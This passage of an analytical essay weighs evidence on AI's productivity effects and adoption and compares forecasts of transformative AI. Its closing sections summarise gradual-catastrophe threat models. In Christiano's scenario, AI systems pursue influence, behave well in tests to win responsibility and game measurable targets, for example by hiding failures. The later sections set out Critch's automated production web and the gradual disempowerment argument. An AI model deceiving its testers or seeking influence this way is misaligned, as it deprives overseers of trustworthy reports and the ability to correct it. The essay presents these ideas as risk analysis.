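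MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's description of programming helps explain the difference. Programmers decide what to build, write and debug it, and then deliver it. Delivery includes testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility if it fails. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work before AI. By the bottleneck formula, doing that third 2.8 times as fast raises output by 27 percent, and doing it infinitely fast raises output by 50 percent.

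The match with the 30 percent rise in releases is partly luck, because Narayanan's "third" is a rough figure and the 180 percent is the top of a range. Still, it shows that a huge increase in code can produce only a modest increase in software, even if nobody is using AI badly. Low demand may be a further limit, judging by the downloads, because an extra app adds little to the economy if few people want it.

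### Light use and constant checking

In most firms, people may simply use AI too little for anyone to notice the effect. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for 1.5 hours a week. If AI let them do three hours' work in that time, it saved them 1.5 hours, or less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay from Second Thoughts, cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours in August 2024 and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. One large order can easily change a firm's sales per employee by more than that.

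Most of the tasks AI might help with are still done without it. Anthropic cites an earlier estimate that language models could help with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs. *The Entry-Level Signal* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure of use, Claude covers only 33 percent of them. That measure leaves out other companies' models, but some of the gap is surely real.

Light use explains the survey results fairly well, but people may have a good reason for using AI lightly. According to Narayanan, the concern they raise most often is reliability. Accuracy scores are a poor guide to reliability. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 70 right. If it fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, the firm can give those 30 to a person and leave the rest to the agent, which saves 70 percent of the staff time. If it fails at random, someone has to check all 100. When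 checking an invoice takes half as long as processing it, and the person then redoes the 30 failures, the firm saves only 20 percent.

Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team's measure of reliability included whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, recognises its own mistakes and avoids damage that is hard to undo. A much more capable model may therefore save only a little more time in offices that have to check all its work.

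### Electric factories and the J-curve

Firms may also need to change how they work. According to Tabarrok, 64 percent of AI-using firms in the Census supplement had changed nothing about their business to use AI, and only 15 percent had built new workflows.

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Machines had to stand within reach of the shafts, which favoured cramped buildings with several floors. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was running.

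At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This brought only modest gains. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over one floor and stop one without stopping the others. Narayanan notes that this took about 40 years to develop and also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

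In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half the increase. Part of the delay was financial, because owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still worked. Fast-growing industries were building new factories anyway, so they could adopt the new design sooner.

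Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how this kind of change can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, roughly tracing a J on a graph. If 100 people at a firm each produce one unit a year, and ten of them stop for the first year to redesign the work and train their colleagues, measured output falls to 90. What those ten build is valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as an investment. If all 100 are producing again two years later, at 1.2 units each, output is 120.

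The J-curve predicts that firms will spend heavily on reorganisation while measured productivity is weak. Most firms in the Census supplement were not spending heavily on it, so hidden investment can't explain much of the missing productivity in ordinary firms, which have mostly not reached the first part of the curve. It is important to check for this spending because otherwise the J-curve could excuse any technology that doesn't work, since its supporters can always say the gains are still to come.

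### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor use cases like electrification to forecast AI's effects. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They still expect its eventual effects to be large, comparing them to those of the industrial revolution. Their view is a slow version of the broad-automation account.

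"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Researchers develop new methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the slowest, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, says it has not really started even in software.

The stages also depend on each other, because developers learn from use. *Lab vs. Life* compares self-driving cars, which have taken about two decades of road trials, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Much of the knowledge in a firm is unwritten, such as the unofficial rule about which customers may pay late, so a laboratory can't train a model on it in advance. Laboratory results can also mislead. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis,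 a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan concludes that no laboratory advance by an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work. He allows that rapid AI self-improvement could be an exception, but thinks many of the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain.

The main reply is that AI could adapt itself to the job, whereas a dynamo couldn't rearrange a factory. If AI could fill a job the way a new hire does, it would use the manager, passwords and training manuals the firm already has for new employees, and the firm would need to reorganise very little.

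Narayanan answers that people expected electric motors to be drop-in replacements too. But power was a small part of a factory's costs, so switching to a cheaper source without changing the building could save only a little. Wages are more than half the cost of producing most goods and services. If AI could replace employees in unchanged firms, the savings would be enormous even before anyone reorganised the work.

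The reply is therefore strong for AI that can learn a job, ask sensible questions and work unsupervised. Today's agents can only partly do this, so the reply doesn't undermine the explanation for small effects so far. But it weakens the forecast that adaptation must take decades, because better AI could remove much of the need to adapt.

### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic's staff use AI heavily and the company has redesigned much of its work around it, so its experience can show what else limits output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026) explains that this ratio counts only sessions employees started themselves, adds up the hours of agents working in parallel, and assumes a 40-hour week for people. An agent hour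 spent on a failed approach counts as much as a useful one.

The number of code changes saved per engineer also rose, to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, following each person over time, and found that engineers produced much more code after adopting agents. Colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so as they started large projects, when they would have written more code anyway.

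The new limit is human attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Even infinitely fast agents would shorten a typical session by only 20 percent if people worked no faster. Employees do other work while agents wait, often with other agents, so not all of the waiting is wasted. But reading everything their agents write would take non-technical staff about half their working week. The share of Claude sessions spent on managing agents, rather than on the work itself, rose from 10 to 22 percent, and the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago.

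Anthropic acknowledges that more code isn't the same as better code or more business (ifeng, *Anthropic报告*, 2026). In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) adds that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the company. Even here, there is much stronger evidence of increased activity than of increased value.

The effect on jobs is also mixed. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of the company's new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff. In an April survey, about a third of managers of machine learning teams said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the company roughly tripled in size in a year, so the number of junior technical staff probably rose.

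Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product transforms work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the company's motives ahead of an expected stock market listing. Anthropic did not publish the raw data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The company is also unusual because its staff understand the technology and their main work, writing code, is what AI does best.

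### What Anthropic's customers describe

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a more varied group of firms. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. These companies are probably keener on AI than most, since they bought an AI product and agreed to discuss it with the seller.

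*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of firms said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two firms described anyone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from firms that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from firms that didn't replace people who left.

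Surveys could easily miss both kinds. A firm that grows with the same staff might truthfully tell the Census Bureau that its employment hasn't changed. Nine of the companies had also cut contracts for outside work such as software development and customer service, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). Many of those contractors were overseas, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 of them. Those losses would not appear in American employment figures.

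The rest of a business can limit what it gains from AI. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. Another company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, hoping to double its reviewers' speed and cut planned hiring by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, but others still take more than ten, and managers have considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

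Employees also have reasons to keep the gains for themselves. One executive complained that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Of the uses whose benefits people described, 55 percent raised the company's output or improved its products, 19 percent cut costs, and only 1 percent gave employees more rest. The last figure is probably too low, since people who hide their free time from a manager may also hide it from an interviewer.

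The uses of AI that people valued most tended to involve more reorganisation of work. Some companies, for example, merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Reorganisation may have made AI more useful, as it did with electric power in factories, but firms may instead have reorganised most around uses that had already proved valuable.

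### Whether a rush could follow

AI's abilities have grown much faster than firms' use of them. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, while the share of American firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points. The gap could close suddenly, but its size doesn't guarantee that it will.

Suppose firms adopt a tenth of the remaining possible uses each year. With 20 uses remaining, they adopt two in a year, and with 60 they adopt six. A wider gap between possible and actual use therefore makes adoption faster but still smooth. A rush happens only if something holds many firms back and then stops doing so for all of them at about the same time.

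Unreliability could hold back much of the savings until agents no longer need checking. In the invoice example, an agent that gets 95 percent of invoices right but fails at random saves 45 percent of the staff time, because someone still has to check everything. If its errors become rare enough that the firm stops checking, it saves nearly all of the time. The last small improvement therefore saves far more time than the earlier ones. Many firms use the same few models, so one release could let thousands of them stop checking at about the same time.

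Firms are less likely to reorganise overnight, because each has its own habits, software and disputes over who is in charge. But consultants can copy a working design from one firm to another, and new firms can start with it, as new factories did with electric motors. Six startups in the Anthropic interviews estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. If their estimates are right and their products are as good as those of older competitors, the older firms may have to reorganise too or lose business. Licences and liability would slow this down in medicine, law and other regulated work.

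Some of the gap may not be real. AI can do some tasks in tests but not reliably at work, so firms that don't automate them haven't overlooked a saving. Removing one obstacle may also reveal another. At Anthropic, for example, agents became faster, but people's limited attention then became a constraint. A rush therefore seems most likely if better AI also needs less human supervision. If supervision remains necessary, a widening gap would more likely lead to a steady acceleration.

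Even a rapid change might not begin with mass layoffs. A firm that loses 15 percent of its staff each year and replaces none of them will have fewer than half left after five years. Neely points out that firms don't have to announce a hiring freeze, so many could be shrinking this way before the public noticed.

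## What each account implies for when transformative AI comes

Forecasts of transformative AI are often about different events. At least three dates matter:

- The capability date is when AI can do most of the work people are now paid for, even if only its developer knows.
- The use date is when AI actually does most of that work.
- The date of visible change is when output, jobs and daily life have changed about as much as they did in the industrial revolution.

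Strictly, transformative AI arrives on the third date, because the term refers to AI's effects. Many of the best-known forecasts are about the first date, or about the even earlier point when AI can do AI research.

### Which date each account is about

The broad-automation account is mainly about the use date. As AI learns each task, firms start handing it over, and the effects add up. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a camp that expects this acceleration to take 5 to 20 years. The article's example is GATE, the Epoch AI model that Erdil helped build. In this view, chips and robots drive most of the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each could make total output grow by 30 percent a year.

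People would have years of warning, since customers, workers and statisticians would see the change under way. The acceleration would last 5 to 20 years, but it could start in 2027 or 2040.

The research-first account is mainly about the capability date. The other camp in the 80,000 Hours article expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while daily life still looks much as it does today. Most of the warning would come from inside the laboratories, and outsiders might get very little of it, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

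The single-discovery account also concerns the capability date, but it implies even less warning, because neither adoption figures nor the pace of existing research would show that someone was about to find a better learning method. The use date might follow quickly, because a system that learned on the job would be easier to integrate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that the point after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome could come before visible change. A society that waits for the economic statistics to move could miss it.

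### What slow adoption is evidence of

Slow adoption is strong evidence against very early dates for widespread use of AI, such as a prediction that it will be doing most office work by the end of 2028. At the start of 2026, only about 2 percent of American firms had handed more than a few tasks over to AI. For the prediction to come true, nearly all the rest would have to do so within three years, and most of them haven't reorganised anything yet.

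Suppose the prediction is only that some laboratory will have AI that *could* do most office work by the end of 2028, because the laboratory will automate its own research in 2027. Florists and accountants would be using AI in 2026 about as much as they are now whether that prediction is right or the capability arrives in 2045, so their current use is weak evidence for either date.

Slow adoption is some evidence that transformative capabilities will arrive late. AI laboratories need revenue from customers, so weak sales would eventually slow their research. Firms may also be holding back because AI agents are unreliable, which would make those agents worse at research too. The evidence is stronger on the broad-automation account, because developers use what they learn from deployment to decide what to train their models on next.

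Fast progress in a laboratory is also weak evidence that AI will come into use early. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he expects the technology to keep developing very fast but to "make its way into the economy more slowly."

### How the indicator decides the answer

The same year's data can easily give very different dates. The share of American businesses using AI has risen since November 2025 at a rate of about 8.3 percentage points a year. If it keeps rising at that rate from 25 percent, half of businesses will use AI by late 2029 and all of them by around the end of 2035.

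Revenue gives much earlier dates. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while Americans' total pay, including benefits, is roughly $15 trillion a year. The gap is about 185-fold, and the time to close it is:

Years = ln(185) / ln(yearly growth factor)

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. The table uses a slightly wider range.

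| Indicator | Assumed growth | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | 8.3 points a year | Every business uses AI | End of 2035 |
| Anthropic's revenue | Threefold a year | Revenue equals US pay | Summer 2031 (4.8 years) |
| Anthropic's revenue | Sixfold a year | Revenue equals US pay | Autumn 2029 (2.9 years) |
| Anthropic's revenue | Twelvefold a year | Revenue equals US pay | End of 2028 (2.1 years) |

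The exact pay figure hardly matters. A broader measure of labour income, about $19 trillion, would add one to three months.

None of these is a forecast. Even if every business used AI, people could still be doing nearly all the work. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first, speed up and then level off, so adoption rarely follows a straight line.

The revenue calculation assumes that a growth rate from a small base will continue until one company takes in as much as the country's entire workforce earns. Revenue also doesn't measure how much work AI does. If AI work cost a tenth as much as human work, AI could do everything Americans are now paid to do with revenue of only $1.5 trillion. Revenue would reach that level in just over a year at twelvefold annual growth, or in 2.7 years at threefold growth.

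Even one indicator can give a wide range of dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI could replace a company's software engineers by looking at how much AI speeds up their coding. In its simplest version, published in August 2026, the speedup minus one doubles at a steady rate until engineers are 20 times as fast:

Months = doubling time × log₂(19 / (current speedup − 1))

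Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or roughly May 2028. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them four times as fast, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, the result is about nine months. A speedup of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in its trials, gives 33 months with Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time.

The AI Futures Project also tried revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete as indicators. All three indicators gave quite similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But its forecasters chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

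### Forecasts for AI research

In November, the same group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

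Both dates are for when AI becomes capable enough to be transformative, and both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Either forecast could therefore turn out wrong because governments or companies took it seriously and slowed development in response.

It also relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled, and AI's share of the acceleration was estimated at 80 percent. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8). If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the same calculation gives at most 1.4-fold. If the share is 80 percent but the total speedup is only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included other companies' models, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold.

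Lifland and colleagues try several methods, most of which predict a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods use the same few measurements from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows progress. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change such dates a lot.

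Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. This could still be consistent with the gradual takeoff Christiano described in 2018, because a 1.7-fold speedup would fit its middle stage.

In an older survey, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The main question was whether effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

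METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians became 20.5 and 18 percent. Much of the gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level, and the groups largely agreed about what would follow for AI research.

They disagreed about what would follow for the world. For every extreme event in the survey, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean human-level AI and expected massive change from it, while the superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. The percentages could easily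 shift with a sample of only 18 people, but the groups were much further apart on visible change than on the pace of AI research.

METR later found a doubling at one company, but that doesn't settle the question. The threefold acceleration would happen in time only if progress averaged about three times its old pace over two years, starting by the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

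In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) choose values for what AI can do and how widely people use it, then calculate the effects on the American economy. They attach no probabilities to the results. "Cognitive work" here means management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
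|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
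| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first five rows are assumptions. The third is the first multiplied by the second, so capability and use count equally. AI that could affect half of all tasks but was used for a tenth of that work would have a smaller reach than AI that could affect 30 percent of tasks and was used for 40 percent of that work.

Only the extreme scenario passes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, which is 3 to 5 percent growth in total factor productivity. The substantial scenario falls short, although growth would be faster than in the best year of the US dot-com boom.

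The productivity results follow fairly directly from the assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI is used for 30 percent of tasks, the gain on each is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour earns 60 percent of income. Multiplying these gives about 14 percent, close to the model's 13.4 percent rise in total factor productivity. The model is useful for working out what a belief about AI implies, but not for testing whether it is right.

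The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues also leave out much of what the other accounts are about. Robots don't improve quickly, and automated research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues call that a likely lower bound, since they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. Even their extreme scenario is a fast version of broad automation. Jones worked on both this projection and the one with Tonetti, but the extreme scenario is still far above the 4 percent extra output that Jones and Tonetti project by 2040, mainly because it assumes that AI spreads through cognitive work much faster than past automation did.

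All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks. A year later, on the model's curves, that share is about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.5 percent. These differences would be hard to see in national statistics, and almost all of the divergence in output and jobs comes after 2027. Small effects on the labour market so far are therefore what we would expect both in the modest scenario and at the start of the extreme one.

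Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. A recession or another shock could hide the early signs.

In Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults, the median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, including some as hard as building working software. But the median respondent expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The public, too, seems to expect a delay between when AI can do work and when people use it for that work.

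### How earlier forecasts have done

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made predictions in *AI 2027* that are specific enough to check. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, although the scenario is often treated as a firm prediction for 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Later data raised this figure to about 75 percent by July, and the group's August estimate was 70 to 90 percent. If METR is right, the speedup from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues were grading their own work, but a forecast that was off by about a quarter on pace did well by the standards of this field.

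The forecasters were much better at predicting what AI could do than how people would respond. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. The scenario also had China's government merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have shifted considerably in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed the group's median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Either the model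 was badly wrong or the new estimate of that speedup is too high, and either would justify wide margins around the group's current dates.

Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for full automation of labour came forward by 48 years. Very little happened in that year to justify such a large shift, which suggests that respondents had no firm view of when full automation would arrive.

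The broad-automation side has a mixed record as well. Erdil and Barnett expected several waves of job losses before AI took over research. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, while more than 90 percent of executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on employment. AI hasn't taken over research yet, so the prediction could still come true, but there is less time left for those waves to come first. People who expected firms to adapt slowly have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change much more slowly than laboratories describes 2026 fairly well.

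The research-first camp has the better record of predicting what AI can do, and the slow-diffusion camp has the better record of predicting how it is used, so I would trust each more on the date it has been good at predicting. I would therefore take seriously the possibility that AI becomes capable enough to be transformative within a few years but isn't used that way until well after. This delay becomes less likely if AI gets reliable enough to fit into firms without much reorganisation, but no forecaster has a track record of predicting that yet.

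## How a gradual arrival could still end in catastrophe

Several writers on AI risk think a gradual arrival might not be much safer than a sudden one. If firms take years to put AI to full use, people should have years to notice and correct mistakes. But in these writers' accounts, people lose control of their economies and governments through a long series of ordinary decisions, none of which stands out as the one to refuse.

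Catastrophe here includes more than extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. A world where people live comfortably but have permanently lost any say in what happens would count. Grey and Segerie also point out that some existential risks don't require any single AI system to misbehave.

### Getting what we can measure

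In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff, described two ways it could go wrong. Both assume that developers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

The first scenario starts with measurement. Trial and error works well only for goals that someone can score quickly. It is easier to train an AI to win a person's vote than to help that person work out whom to vote for, and easier to train it to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. AI would make this worse because it can search through far more ways of raising a score, including ways that defeat the score's purpose.

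Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first this may well improve policing, but later the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to hide failures or make complaining difficult. The city notices and adds another measure, such as a survey of victims. Fixes like this work for a while, but the system may eventually become too complicated for people to design them. The city would then need AI to design the fixes, and would have to train that AI on something measurable too.

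People might keep getting richer throughout a gradual catastrophe. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong, so most people might never agree that something was. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

It is plausible that measures would drift away from their purpose, since schools already teach to the test without AI. It is much less certain that people would lose the ability to repair the measures. AI could also help them understand complicated systems. But to train an AI to do this, developers would have to distinguish real understanding from the feeling of understanding, and the feeling is easier to measure.

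In Christiano's other story, AI systems try to gain influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that aimed at influence would have a good reason to perform well, because it would then get more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour might not weed it out, since behaving well in tests would serve the same aim. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Developers change models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

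AI systems that seek influence could do useful work for years, until society depended on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures ("going out with a bang"). Smaller failures could serve as warnings, but if developers fixed each one promptly, there might never be a medium-sized failure alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

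### Firms that trade with each other

In Christiano's stories, the trouble comes from how developers train AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, attributes more of it to competition.

Critch imagines software that helps managers run a company and works so well that it replaces most of them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading with each other because they can agree on deals faster than firms run by people. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

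For a long time this makes goods very cheap, which is partly why nobody can stop it. The main test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Company boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the firms use up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up with their customers. In the bank version, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries loosen their rules too. All the versions end the same way. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company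 down, would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome.

The ending of Critch's story is its weakest part, because it requires either AI that serves its owners poorly or owners who can't cooperate even to stay alive. A fully automated firm can still serve its shareholders, who need drinking water. If every company's AI faithfully did what its owners wanted, the water would be lost only if the owners couldn't agree on a rule to protect it. Such failures do happen, as when fishing crews overfish even though they all want fish next year. But in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although firms made money from them.

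### Why institutions serve people

Owners might protect themselves and still neglect everyone else. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why they might be able to.

People influence institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. An employer needs workers who could quit, and a government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

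1. Governments and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI will weaken each of these needs.
3. Institutions that need people less will serve them less, unless votes, property or the law make them.
4. Votes, property and the law won't be enough, because AI also weakens people's hold on the institutions that uphold them.
5. By the time most people notice, going back will cost too much.

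If all five are true, people could lose their influence permanently without anyone having planned it.

The usual evidence for premise 1 comes from oil-dependent countries. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their citizens because most of their income doesn't come from citizens' work. Its claim that most people in these countries live in "abject poverty" is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy with generous public services, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work.

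Pensioners are another awkward case for premise 1. Most do no paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. So the premise is probably true as worded, but nobody knows how large a part "partly" refers to.

On premise 2, the three needs would weaken at different speeds. Firms still need labour, since few have handed much work to AI. Tax revenue could become a problem sooner. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that when labour's share of income falls, government deficits grow, because governments tax labour more heavily than capital.

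For example, suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital. If wages fall from 60 to 40 percent of national income, tax revenue falls from 24 to 21 percent of national income. Workers' share of that revenue falls from 75 to 57 percent, so the government still relies on them for most of it. In the paper's baseline model, automation also raises output and wages, although it makes public services relatively more expensive. If the economy in this example grew by about 15 percent, the government would collect as much as before. Its need for taxpayers would therefore weaken slowly, unless wages collapsed.

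Governments' need for their citizens' consent might hardly change for years and then disappear quickly once machines could do the work of police and soldiers. This would probably be the most dangerous loss, because unpopular governments have often fallen when their own forces refused to defend them.

### Owners and voters

Tom Davidson, who also modelled takeoff speeds, largely accepts premise 3 but disputes premise 4 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if people no longer earn wages, income will still go to the people who own capital. They could have AI invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, adds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

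*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) replies that each safeguard relies on another one. People who worry about the economy are told that the state can regulate it, those who worry about the state are told that culture will keep it in check, and those who worry about culture are told that people with money will shape it. Each answer is reasonable, but the state, the economy and culture would all come to rely less on people at the same time. The stakes would also be higher, because someone who loses their savings today can still get a job, while someone living entirely on shares would depend completely on the state to protect them.

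People could also keep power in name only. British officials collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in how much they collect or where it goes. This example also supports the critics' view, because people noticed English kings losing their power, as when Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

Davidson concludes that extreme concentration of power, with a few owners and officials in control, is more likely than a future in which developers solve alignment but all humans still lose power. Davidson guesses that the latter is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

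This objection is strong against the claim that *everyone* would lose influence, but much weaker against the claim that most people would, which would be bad enough. Davidson agrees that markets and competition could concentrate power in this way even if nobody set out to seize it.

### Whether firms would want safer AI

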